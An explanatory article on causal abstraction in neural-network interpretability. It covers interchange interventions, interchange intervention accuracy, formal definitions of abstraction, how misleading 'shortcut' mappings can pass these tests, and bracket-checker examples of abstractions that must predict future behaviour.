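# Causal abstraction criteria in interpretability and how they rule out shortcuts

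## Causal abstraction and the shortcut problem

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple model of a complicated system describes that system correctly. It grew out of research on causality, and scientists have used it to analyse weather patterns, human brains and artificial neural networks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain neural networks by the algorithms they run internally, use it to judge explanations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Abstraction* that a wide range of the field's methods are special cases of it.

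Interpretability researchers need a standard for judging claims about a network's algorithm because nobody writes that algorithm down. Training adjusts a very large set of numerical weights until the outputs are good, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the resulting strategies as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Anyone with the weights can trace every multiplication, but the weights do not include a statement such as "it adds the first two numbers and then adds the third", which a person can understand and use to predict what the network will do on new inputs. Researchers can use causal abstraction to test such a statement by changing a quantity in the algorithm, making the matching change inside the network, and checking whether the two still agree. However, a network can sometimes pass this check without running the algorithm.

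### Networks and algorithms as causal models

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another, and the last layer gives the output. The list of activations at one layer is called a hidden state. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), so it has a separate hidden state for each token at each layer.

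A causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a function for each variable that sets its value from the values of others. For example, an algorithm for adding three numbers a, b and c has three input variables, an intermediate variable S1 = a + b, and an output S1 + c. A neural network can also be described as a causal model, in which every activation is a variable and the weights determine the function that sets it. The algorithm that the network might implement is called the high-level model.

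An intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value, ignores the function that would normally set it, and recomputes everything downstream. If c is 3 and someone sets S1 to 20, the adding algorithm returns 23 whatever a and b were. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adopts the view from the philosophy of science that explaining something partly means answering questions about what would have happened had things been different. Intervening on an algorithm's intermediate steps answers many such questions about them. If the network really runs the algorithm, those answers should hold for the network too.

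### Why matching outputs does not reveal the algorithm

The obvious test is to compare outputs. This eliminates algorithms that get the task wrong, but usually more than one algorithm gets it right.

Hierarchical equality, a task from developmental and cognitive psychology, illustrates the problem. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. In symbols, the answer is (w = x) = (y = z). So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a small three-layer network to solve this task perfectly and then considered three algorithms it might be running. The first works out whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. The second works out only whether the left pair matches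 and leaves the rest to a single final step. The third stores the identity of the first object and does all the comparing at the end. All three are correct on every possible input, so testing inputs and outputs cannot favour one over the others.

Trained networks can produce the same outputs using different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examined networks that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Some used the Clock algorithm, which researchers already knew, while others used a different one, the Pizza algorithm, or something more complicated. Some ran several copies of an algorithm in parallel. The algorithm may also be one that a person would not guess. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized language models and concluded that they represent numbers on a helix and add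 by manipulating it, a method that can't be inferred from correct sums alone.

### Why finding information in a hidden state does not show that the network uses it

Researchers can instead examine the network's internals with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a hidden state. For example, a probe might predict a + b from the activations of an adding network. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that anything later in the network depends on it.

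In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) constructed a network in which a probe can read meaningful values from units that have no effect on the output. The network receives three numbers, i, j and k, and has three hidden units, which hold i + j, i + j + k, and k respectively. A probe reads i + j perfectly from the first unit and k perfectly from the third, as one would expect if the network added i and j and then added k. But the output only copies the second unit, so removing the other two would not change it.

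The same gap appears in networks that nobody built to have it. In the same paper, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and looked for where it represented the relation between the two sentences' object noun phrases. Probes found the relation at nearly every location, and correcting for what a probe can learn through its own capacity hardly changed this result. Interventions showed that the relation affected the output at only a few locations. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model trained to count shapes and found mismatches in both directions between what probes could recover and what affected the answer. In the final layers, probes on the image patches containing objects recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' activations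 left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, but replacing the patches' activations could change the answer.

In a larger language model, the gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses is one of degree. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B and broke the model's hidden state into thousands of learned features. Deleting random features flipped 1% of the model's true-or-false answers. Deleting features that the probe weighted heavily, but to which the model's output was not especially sensitive, flipped about 6%, and deleting features that ranked high on both counts flipped up to 27%.

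Deleting a component shows whether it matters to the output but gives little evidence of what it represents, and a claim about an algorithm is a claim about what components represent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore treats deletion as a test of whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, and uses interchange interventions to test whether it is sufficient.

### The interchange intervention

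Suppose a network adds three numbers correctly, and we hypothesize that its hidden state at location L1 plays the role of S1 = a + b. Geiger and colleagues (2021) test this with two inputs, a base and a source.

On the base input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm computes S1 = 3 and returns 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), it computes S1 = 9 and returns 15. If we run the algorithm on the base again but replace S1 with its value from the source, it returns 9 + 3 = 12. We can do the same to the network by running it on both inputs, copying the hidden state at L1 from the source run into the base run, and letting the remaining layers finish. If L1 plays the role of S1, the network should also return 12.

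The trial is informative because 12 is not the correct sum for either input. If the network ignored L1, the output would stay at 6. If L1 held the full total and the output depended only on L1, the output would be 15. If L1 held only the first number, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

This operation is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. Geiger (2023), in *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, stresses that it sets a representation to a value the network produces on some real input. This distinguishes it from methods that push activations in a direction the researcher chooses.

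One success proves little. With digits from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 possible inputs and hence a million ordered pairs of base and source. The hypothesis about L1 requires agreement on all of them, and a full account of the network also needs a location that plays the role of c. (The formal definitions make this precise.)

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks seldom agree with an algorithm on every swap, so researchers report a proportion, the interchange intervention accuracy or IIA:

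IIA = (swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output) ÷ (swaps tried)

If every base input serves as its own source, the swap changes nothing and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) reduces to ordinary accuracy. IIA measures more than accuracy only on pairs in which the base and source differ.

Geiger and colleagues' paper on hierarchical equality uses a network that is small enough to check by hand and shows how the measure behaves. The network computes "p and q" for two inputs that are each 0 (false) or 1 (true). It has two hidden units, H1 and H2, and outputs true when their sum exceeds 1.8.

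| Input (p, q) | H1 | H2 | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

The network's outputs are all correct. Suppose the claim is that H1 holds p and H2 holds q. With (0, 1) as base and (1, 1) as source, swapping p in the algorithm gives "true and true", which is true. Swapping H1 in the network gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network returns false and the claim fails. Stanford AI Lab's introduction to the method recommends IIA because a network can have perfect accuracy on its task and still depart from the algorithm under intervention.

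Rotating the pair (H1, H2) by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that equal p and q exactly, and swapping these coordinates succeeds every time. So despite the earlier failure, the network does keep p and q separate, but not in individual units. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is based on this observation and learns such rotations automatically.

Interventions with learned rotations could also distinguish the algorithms for hierarchical equality. If the base input is (A, A, B, B) and the source input is (A, C, D, D), swapping in the source's left equality changes it from true to false, so the answer becomes false. Swapping in the source's first object replaces A with A, so the answer stays true. Over many such swaps, Geiger and colleagues found an IIA of 100% for the algorithm that computes both equalities. For the algorithm that stores the first object, IIA never rose above 55%, and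 guessing would give about 50%.

### Shortcuts and where they enter

A shortcut is a mapping between a network and an algorithm that scores well on the test even though the network does not use that algorithm to compute its output. An explanation is faithful if it describes how the network computes its outputs, not only what they are.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) illustrate the danger with a thought experiment in *Parasite Features*. A language model matches verbs to their subjects, so that "the key" takes "is" and "the keys" takes "are". A neuron is added that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman, but it has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. The hypothesis under test, which is false, is that the subject's gender decides whether the verb is singular or plural. A mapping can combine the added neuron with the direction in the hidden state that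 does control the verb's number, and treat the combination as a single variable. Swapping that variable between a sentence about a man and a sentence about a woman can then change the verb's number, as the hypothesis predicts, even though the model never uses gender to choose the verb. Sutter and colleagues conclude that agreement under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

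Such a test involves several choices, and a shortcut can enter at each. The first is the target, or what the abstraction has to get right. If it only has to match ordinary outputs, all three algorithms for hierarchical equality pass. Matching outputs under intervention is a stricter requirement, and a researcher may want one that is stricter still. For example, *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) considers how a network will respond to further training, which its current output does not necessarily determine.

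Whether a claim passes also depends on how hidden states are mapped to variables. A 20-degree rotation made a true claim about the "p and q" network pass, but a flexible enough mapping lets false claims pass too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if any invertible mapping is allowed. They also reached 100% IIA on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

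An intervention can mislead when it puts the network in a state that no input produces. To illustrate the idea of an intervention, Geiger and colleagues set H1 to 1.34 on the input (0, 1). The sum rises to 2.28 and the output turns true, as it would if H1 held p. But no input takes H1 above 0.94. An interchange intervention instead gives H1 the value it has on (1, 1), which leaves the output false and refutes the claim that H1 holds p. Someone free to choose any value could have seemed to confirm that claim. Interchange interventions can also mislead, because they can combine values that never occur together. For example, no input to this network gives both H1 = 0.60 and H2 = 0.94.

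A claim may also hold on some inputs and fail on others. Geiger and colleagues tested the noun-phrase relation in BERT on 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly. At the best location, they found 383 examples among which every swap agreed with the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of BERT on those 383 examples, which is a much narrower claim than saying that BERT runs the algorithm. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) turns this into a procedure that sorts inputs by whether swaps between them succeed, then trains a classifier to predict where the abstraction will hold.

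Scoring can mislead even when everything else is in order. The "p and q" network allows sixteen swaps of H1. Fifteen give the output predicted by the claim that H1 holds p, so the IIA is 94%. But twelve of the sixteen do not change the algorithm's answer, so a unit with no influence on the output would score 75%. On the four swaps that should change the answer, H1 scores 75% and the unit with no influence scores zero. Geiger and colleagues call the input pairs for such swaps "impactful", and they counted a set of examples as support for an algorithm only if it contained at least one impactful pair.

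## Formal definitions of causal abstraction

A formal definition of causal abstraction must specify which change in the algorithm matches a given change in the network, and for how many such changes the algorithm and network must agree. Researchers have proposed a series of definitions since 2017. Most of the stricter ones exist because someone found two largely unrelated models that satisfied a looser one.

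In all the definitions, L is the low-level model, here the neural network, and H is the high-level model. The function τ (tau) maps each complete state of L, meaning a value for every variable, to a complete state of H. The function ω (omega) maps interventions on L to interventions on H. Run(L_i) is the complete state of L after intervention i.

### Exact transformation

The loosest of these definitions, exact transformation, comes from Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. In the version without randomness that *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* uses, H is an exact transformation of L if

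τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω translates. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the resulting state. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. For the adding network, copying the hidden state at L1 from (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) translates to setting S1 to 9, and both routes should end at an output of 12.

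Rubenstein and colleagues worked with random inputs, so their equation compares probability distributions. One of their motivating cases is total cholesterol, which scientists once treated as a cause of heart disease. Experiments that changed it through diet gave conflicting results. The total is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. Two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the heart, so no model that contains only the total can satisfy the equation. But a model of only the average cause and the average effect is an exact transformation of the detailed model if many small causes act linearly on many small effects, each cause has the same total influence, and interventions set all the causes together.

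The definition also requires that every permitted intervention on H have at least one counterpart in L, and that ω preserve order. Preserving order means that if one low-level intervention extends another by fixing further variables, its translation must extend the other's translation. To see why this matters, suppose that X1 is always 1 unless an intervention changes it, and that H has a variable for the sum X1 + X2. Setting X2 to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting both to 0 makes it 0. If ω translated these as "set the sum to 1" and "set the sum to 0", the equation would hold. But the second intervention extends the first in L, and its translation cannot do the same in H because the sum cannot be both 1 and 0.

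### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

Exact transformation still lets unrelated models pass, as Beckers and Halpern (2018) showed in *Abstracting Causal Models*. Any two models pass if each has a single fixed input, no interventions are permitted, and τ maps every state of one model to the one state that the other reaches. The equation then holds in both directions, whatever the models compute. An interpretability researcher who checks an explanation on one example without intervening is in this position. Beckers and Halpern's first remedy, uniform transformation, requires the equation to hold for every probability distribution over inputs. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) points out that the original definition also lets τ rearrange equally probable values, even when the rearrangement makes no causal sense.

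Uniform transformation also has a counterexample. In one model, X2 copies X1. In another, X1 and X2 are independent. The copying model permits only interventions that set X1, and the independent model permits only interventions that set both variables to the same value. τ leaves every value unchanged, and ω pairs "set X1 to 1" with "set both to 1". The models agree under every permitted intervention, in both directions, although X1 causes X2 in only one of them.

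The problem is that ω pairs different interventions on variables that τ treats as the same. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. For each low-level intervention, they take the set of all low-level states that contain the values it fixes and apply τ to every state in the set. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states that contain certain fixed values, the intervention translates to fixing those values. Otherwise, it has no translation, and the equation does not apply to it. When τ is the identity map, "set X1 to 1" can only translate to itself, so the counterexample fails.

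H is a τ-abstraction of L if two conditions hold. The equation must hold with this ω on every input, under some fixed matching of L's inputs to H's, and τ must map at least one state of L to each state of H. Without the condition on τ, H could contain more detail than L. For example, one could add a switch to H that is on in every translated state, and let H behave arbitrarily when the switch is off. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) calls exact transformation "arguably too flexible" and therefore builds on τ-abstraction.

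Strong abstraction also requires that every possible intervention on H have a counterpart in L, and that the equation hold for every low-level intervention that has a translation. Beckers and Halpern give the example of a grid of 100 by 100 black and white pixels, which H summarises by the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts can never differ by more than 2,500. An intervention therefore cannot set the upper count to 5,000 and leave the left count free to take any value. Only interventions that set both counts have counterparts in the grid, which is enough for a τ-abstraction but not for a strong one.

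The weaker definition is still useful. Kinetic and potential energy summarise an object's mass, velocity and height. Fixing the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, so by the rule above this intervention translates to doing nothing, even though it changes the energies. The two energies are therefore not a strong abstraction of these variables. They are a τ-abstraction if we permit only interventions that set mass, velocity and height together, and Beckers and Halpern regard this abstraction as sensible.

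Constructive abstraction is the strictest definition in Beckers and Halpern's series. It requires a strong abstraction in which each high-level variable has its own, non-overlapping group of low-level variables. One further group may hold low-level variables that have no counterpart in H. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates the definition by splitting τ into separate functions τ1, …, τn, one for each high-level variable. Beckers and Halpern expected this definition to be the most useful in practice. They also conjectured that, under a few technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive.

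### Hierarchical equality in a small ReLU network

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* illustrates constructive abstraction with a network small enough to run by hand. The network solves hierarchical equality for binary inputs. In the algorithm, B1 is 1 (true) if the first pair of inputs matches, B2 is 1 if the second pair matches, and the answer C is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal.

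The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units and one output. Every unit after the inputs applies the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The first hidden layer computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3).

If the first pair matches, h1 and h2 are both 0. If it differs, one of them is 1. Write s for h1 + h2 and t for h3 + h4. The second hidden layer computes

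k1 = ReLU(s − t), k2 = ReLU(t − s), k3 = s, k4 = t,

and the output is

y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99·k3 − 0.99·k4).

An output of 0 means true, and anything above 0 means false.

| Input | Pairs | h1 to h4 | k1 to k4 | Sum before the last ReLU | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | both match | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | true |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | both differ | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | true |
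| (1, 0, 1, 1) | only the first differs | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | false |

The last two weights have to be negative. If they were +0.99, (1, 0, 0, 1) would give 1.98 and the network would return false, although the values differ within each pair. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use a larger network of the same form for this task, with weights of −(1 − ε) for a small ε.

To show that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of this network, we assign h1 and h2 to B1 and set B1 to 1 when h1 and h2 are equal. We assign h3 and h4 to B2 in the same way, assign y to C, and ignore the second hidden layer. With (1, 0, 1, 1) as the base and (1, 1, 0, 0) as the source, we then replace the base value of B1 with its source value. In the algorithm, B1 changes from 0 to 1, B2 stays at 1, and the answer becomes true. In the network, h1 and h2 become 0, every later unit becomes 0, and the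 output is also true.

An equally natural assignment, B1 to k3 and B2 to k4, fails. The unit k3 is 0 when the first pair matches and 1 when it differs, so a probe could read B1 from it perfectly, and k4 holds B2 in the same way. But if we copy k3 from the same source into the same base, k1 keeps its old value of 1, and the network outputs 1 (false) while the algorithm returns true. This happens because the output also depends on the comparison in k1 and k2, which the swap does not update.

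Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment of this kind consists of three operations. Here we first drop the second hidden layer, so that y depends directly on the first layer. We then merge h1 and h2 into one variable, and h3 and h4 into another. Finally we merge values, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both count as "differ". Each operation discards a distinction, and the abstraction is correct only if we can still predict the effects of interventions from the remaining variables.

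### The version that practitioners test

The rule "B1 is 1 when h1 and h2 are equal" must be restricted to values of h1 and h2 that some input can produce. Suppose someone sets both units to 1 on the input (1, 1, 0, 0). The units are equal, so the algorithm still returns true. But s is now 2, the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the network returns false. No input can produce this state, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 cannot both be positive.

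Beckers and Halpern require each function from a group of low-level variables to cover every value the group could take. Geiger and colleagues permit partial functions, which leave some values without a translation, and use them to define what an interchange intervention analysis tests. The researcher chooses the groups and specifies how the network's inputs correspond to the algorithm's. These choices determine each function, which maps the hidden values the network produces on an input to the value the high-level variable takes when the algorithm runs on the corresponding input. Hidden values that no input produces have no translation.

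If two inputs produce the same hidden values in a group but different values of the high-level variable, no function can map the group's hidden values to that variable, so the claimed abstraction is false.

In the ReLU network, h1 and h2 can only be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the same goes for h3 and h4. That leaves nine combinations, and the network agrees with the algorithm on all of them. Geiger and colleagues' larger network takes four objects, each with one of three possible shapes, so there are 81 inputs. Swapping one intermediate variable gives 81² = 6,561 pairs of base and source, and swapping both from separate sources gives 81³ = 531,441 combinations. Because these numbers grow so quickly, researchers can test only a sample of the combinations in larger models.

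Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is also weaker than exact transformation because it compares only the outputs after an intervention, whereas exact transformation requires every high-level variable to agree. A network could therefore reach 100% IIA even if an intermediate variable that the researcher did not swap had the wrong value, as long as the error never affected the output in the tests.

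### Lossy mappings and projected abstractions

The states (0, 0) and (1, 1) for h1 and h2 conflicted because they share one high-level value but have different effects. Existing definitions exclude such mappings by requiring that two low-level values share a high-level value only if, on every input, they lead to the same high-level values downstream. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) calls this the abstract invariance condition. Total cholesterol violates this condition. In the ReLU network, the conflict disappears once we exclude states that no input produces, but in many systems both conflicting values occur.

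In Xia and Bareinboim's insurance example, a claim is approved with probability 0.9 under one cheap plan, 0.1 under another, and 0.9 under an expensive plan. If an analyst groups the plans into "cheap" and "expensive", the probability of approval when a customer gets a cheap plan has no single value, because it depends on which cheap plan the customer gets. Xia and Bareinboim expect this problem to be common in practice, because compressing data always discards something and it is usually hard to check that the discarded part has no effect.

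They propose projected abstractions, which treat the discarded information as randomness. Setting the plan to "cheap" means drawing a cheap plan from a distribution, so fixing one value in H corresponds to choosing randomly among several interventions on L. In their example, one company offers the good cheap plan four times as often as the bad one, and the other company does the reverse. If the draw follows each company's mix, the chance of approval is 0.74 with the first company and 0.26 with the second. The company therefore matters even among customers with cheap plans, although in the detailed model it affects approval only through the plan.

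Projected abstraction makes causal questions about compressed data answerable, which was Xia and Bareinboim's goal, but it is a considerably weaker standard for claims about a network's algorithm. Its predictions are averages, so a swap between two particular inputs may have no single correct output. A variable that combines two opposing mechanisms can also qualify, as "cheap" does here. A researcher who uses a projected abstraction to explain a network would need to report how much the effects vary within each high-level value.

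### Approximate abstraction

Approximate abstraction measures how far a network departs from the equation. Geiger and colleagues' general definition has the form

score = S over i drawn from P of Sim(τ(Run(L_i)), Run(H_ω(i))).

Sim measures the similarity or distance between the two resulting states, P is a probability distribution over interventions, and S is a statistic such as the mean. IIA is the special case in which S is the mean and Sim is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* instead uses the largest distance any intervention produces.

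Whether an algorithm counts as a good approximation can depend on the statistic used to measure its error. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, an algorithm that adds only multiples of ten approximates the addition of whole numbers. If we round everything down to the nearest ten, the correct sum 17 + 25 = 42 becomes 40, but the algorithm computes 10 + 20 = 30. This error of 10 occurs whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which is 45% of the time if all last digits are equally likely. The mean error is therefore 4.5, the largest error is 10, and the share of exact agreement is 55%. Whether these figures make the algorithm a good approximation depends on its intended use.

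The gap between the mean and the worst case matters most for interpretability when failures are rare but systematic. In the "p and q" network, the claim that H1 holds p has an IIA of 94% but fails a worst-case standard because of a single swap. The choice of P also matters, because the same claim scores only 75% if P is limited to swaps that should change the answer.

### Abstraction under translation

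Constructive abstraction sorts whole units into groups, but a unit in a trained network often contributes to several quantities, so Geiger and colleagues allow a change of variables before the grouping. A bijective translation re-expresses the model's state in new variables without losing information. To run the model in the new variables, one translates back to the original variables, applies the original functions and translates the result forward. H is an abstraction under translation of L if H is a constructive abstraction of some translated version of L.

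Abstraction under translation is less strict than constructive abstraction but stricter than exact transformation. Every constructive abstraction is an abstraction under translation, because the translation can be the identity. Every abstraction under translation is also an exact transformation, because Geiger and colleagues prove that bijective translations are exact transformations, and composing two exact transformations gives another.

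The rotation in the "p and q" network is a translation of this kind. In rounded numbers, p = 0.94·H1 + 0.34·H2 and q = −0.34·H1 + 0.94·H2. To set p to 1 without changing q, we must set H1 to 0.94 − 0.34·q and H2 to 0.34 + 0.94·q. On the input (0, 1), where q is 1, this gives 0.60 and 1.28, the same values the network has on (1, 1).

An ordinary intervention sets a variable to a constant, so it cannot produce these new values, which both depend on the q that the network computes. Geiger and colleagues introduce a broader operation, the interventional, which takes the model's existing functions and returns new ones. Since this includes every possible way of rewriting a model, they single out sets of interventionals that behave like ordinary interventions. Operations on different variables must give the same result in either order, and when two operations act on the same variable, the later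 one must override the earlier one. Setting individual digits of a number meets both conditions. We can set the tens digit and the units digit in either order, for example, so each digit behaves like a separate variable even though the model stores a single number. Flipping a variable between 0 and 1 fails the second condition, because a second flip restores the original value instead of giving the same result as a single flip.

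In experiments, researchers usually translate one hidden state at a time with an invertible function called an alignment map. A distributed interchange intervention applies this map to the hidden states from the base and source inputs, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, applies the inverse map, and runs the rest of the network. An ordinary interchange intervention is the case where the map is the identity.

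### A circuit that passes only after an odd intervention

The definition sets no limit on how complicated the translation may be. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* illustrates this with a circuit called M*, which also solves hierarchical equality. M* computes D1, which is 1 if the first pair matches, and computes the final answer, D2, directly from all four inputs. The output C copies D2, and nothing depends on D1.

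The algorithm that compares B1 with B2 is an abstraction under translation of M*, even though M* has no variable for whether the second pair matches and nothing downstream depends on D1, its variable for the first pair. The translation renames D1 to B1 and replaces D2 with a new variable B2, which is 1 when D1 and D2 are equal. B2 therefore shows whether the second pair matches, because D2 equals the final answer, which agrees with D1 in exactly the cases where the second pair matches. The translation loses no information, because comparing B1 with B2 recovers D2. In the new variables, C is 1 when B1 equals B2, so the translated circuit is the original algorithm.

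On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), D1, D2 and C are all 0. In the algorithm, setting B1 to 1 changes the answer to 1. In M*, setting D1 to 1 has no effect on C. The translation therefore maps setting B1 to 1 to an operation that sets D1 to 1 and also replaces the function for D2 with one that checks only whether the second pair matches. This changes both D2 and C to 1. The change in C comes entirely from the new function for D2, which computes something that M* had no separate component for. The operation also depends on earlier interventions, because if someone has already set B2, it must give D2 a constant value instead.

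A standard experiment would not expose this. We can treat D1 and D2 as a hidden state and perform distributed interchange interventions with the translation as the alignment map. Every swap of B1 or B2 gives the output that the algorithm predicts, so IIA is 100%. All four combinations of D1 and D2 occur on ordinary inputs, so a rule against unnatural states would not exclude the translation either. Allowing only rotations as alignment maps would exclude it, because B2 is not a linear function of D1 and D2.

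Geiger, Harding and Icard, who devised the example, conclude from the theory that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction under translation of that system. They do not hold that this condition is sufficient. Translations must also be restricted in some way, because Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that almost any network can be matched to any algorithm when they are unrestricted.

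### The compositional account

By 2026 researchers had proposed many definitions of abstraction but had not agreed on which one suited which purpose. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) use category theory, the mathematics of how processes compose, to show that many of these definitions are instances of one condition. *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022) had already reviewed several category-theoretic definitions, but Lorenz and Tull cover a wider range of definitions.

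One formal definition of causal abstraction starts with queries, which are questions about a model. For example, a query might be what the model outputs for a given input, or what it outputs for that input when we set variable Z to a given value. An abstraction pairs high-level queries with low-level ones and supplies translations τ between values at the two levels. For each pair, answering the low-level query and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the input and then answering the high-level query. In category theory, translations that satisfy this condition for every pair form a natural transformation.

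This pattern covers exact transformation, constructive abstraction, abstraction based on interchange interventions, distributed abstraction and versions for counterfactual questions. They differ in their queries and in the direction of the pairing. A downward abstraction assigns a low-level query to each high-level one. For example, it pairs "set B1 to some value" with setting specific low-level units. An upward abstraction starts with concrete low-level interventions, such as "set h1 and h2 to 0", and assigns high-level interventions to some of them. Researchers usually present causal abstraction in the upward form, but Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward form is more fundamental for many common definitions.

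Lorenz and Tull's framework also leads to mechanism-level abstraction, a stricter definition than constructive abstraction. Constructive abstraction compares the answers to queries, which can involve many steps of the model at once. Mechanism-level abstraction requires each step of the algorithm to correspond to an arrangement of low-level steps that produces the same result after translation. They prove which groupings of low-level variables make this possible, but leave open how often typical abstractions meet the stricter standard.

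## What the abstraction has to predict: current outputs or unseen future operations

All the definitions so far require the network and the high-level model to agree, but they let the researcher choose what the two must agree on. A high-level model that only has to match current outputs can ignore distinctions that matter once the network processes more text or someone trains it further. The causal target is what the high-level model must get right, and interpretability researchers work with four such targets.

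| Causal target | What the researcher checks | What success allows the researcher to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on listed inputs | Network and high-level model give the same answers on a fixed list | The high-level model can stand in for the network on that list |
| Outputs under intervention | They still agree after matching interchange interventions | On the inputs tested, changing the mapped part of a hidden state changes the output as the high-level model predicts |
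| New inputs and later operations | They agree on inputs, continuations and interventions that played no part in finding the mapping | The high-level model predicts what the network, as it stands, will do next |
| Behaviour after further training | They agree about which answers change when someone trains the network on new data | The high-level model predicts how the network will adapt |

An abstraction that meets one target is not guaranteed to meet another. A researcher can test a network on thousands of new inputs without locating any of its internal variables. A high-level model that correctly predicts the result of every interchange intervention can still mispredict how training will change the network, because two networks with the same outputs may change differently when trained on the same new data.

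### A bracket checker

Suppose a recurrent network reads brackets from left to right and outputs after each one whether the string so far is balanced. Its hidden state holds everything it retains from earlier brackets. The network outputs "not balanced" after both "(" and "((". After one more ")", the correct outputs differ, because "()" is balanced and "(()" is not.

If the abstraction only has to predict whether the string so far is balanced, two high-level states are enough, and the hidden states after "(" and "((" both map to "not balanced". This mapping gives the correct answer for every string. But the current high-level state doesn't always determine the next one. Adding ")" balances "(" but not "((", and the mapping discards the number of unclosed parentheses, which distinguishes the two cases.

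If the high-level model must also predict outputs after further brackets, the two hidden states must map to different high-level states. The model then needs one state for each number of open brackets, plus one for strings such as "())", which no continuation can balance.

The choice also affects what an interchange intervention can reveal. Suppose we use "(" as the base and "((" as the source, and copy the source's hidden state into the base run. If we read the answer immediately, it is "not balanced", as both high-level models predict. If we let the run continue with ")", the predictions differ. The two-state model predicts that the swap makes no difference, because both hidden states represent "not balanced". The counting model predicts that the swap changes the answer from "balanced" to "not balanced", and a network that counts will show this change.

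Telling two states apart can take more than one extra bracket. Five open brackets and six give the same answer under every continuation of up to four brackets, and their answers first differ after five closing brackets.

### States defined by their futures

Automata theory has a general form of this idea. Let L be the set of strings that a machine should accept, here the balanced ones. Two strings x and x′ are Myhill–Nerode equivalent if

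xw ∈ L exactly when x′w ∈ L, for every continuation w.

The empty continuation counts too, so equivalent strings always get the same current answer, but sharing a current answer doesn't guarantee equivalence. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite-state machine can recognise L if and only if this relation sorts all strings into finitely many classes. The classes correspond exactly to the states of the smallest such machine, as Park and Choi explain in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026).

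Bracket strings with unlimited nesting fall into infinitely many classes. If we allow at most three open brackets at once, there are five classes: strings with zero, one, two or three open brackets, and strings that no continuation can balance. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) gives a bound for such cases. If two states of a machine with |Q| states are not equivalent, some continuation of at most |Q| − 1 symbols separates them. For the five-state checker that means at most four brackets, so the current answer and 30 continuations are enough to tell whether any two states are equivalent. The bound applies to the machine, though, and a network that imitates it imperfectly may still fail on longer continuations.

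Ordinary text does not follow fixed rules, so the same idea needs a version with probabilities. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two histories s and s′ into the same causal state when

P(future | s) = P(future | s′), for every possible future.

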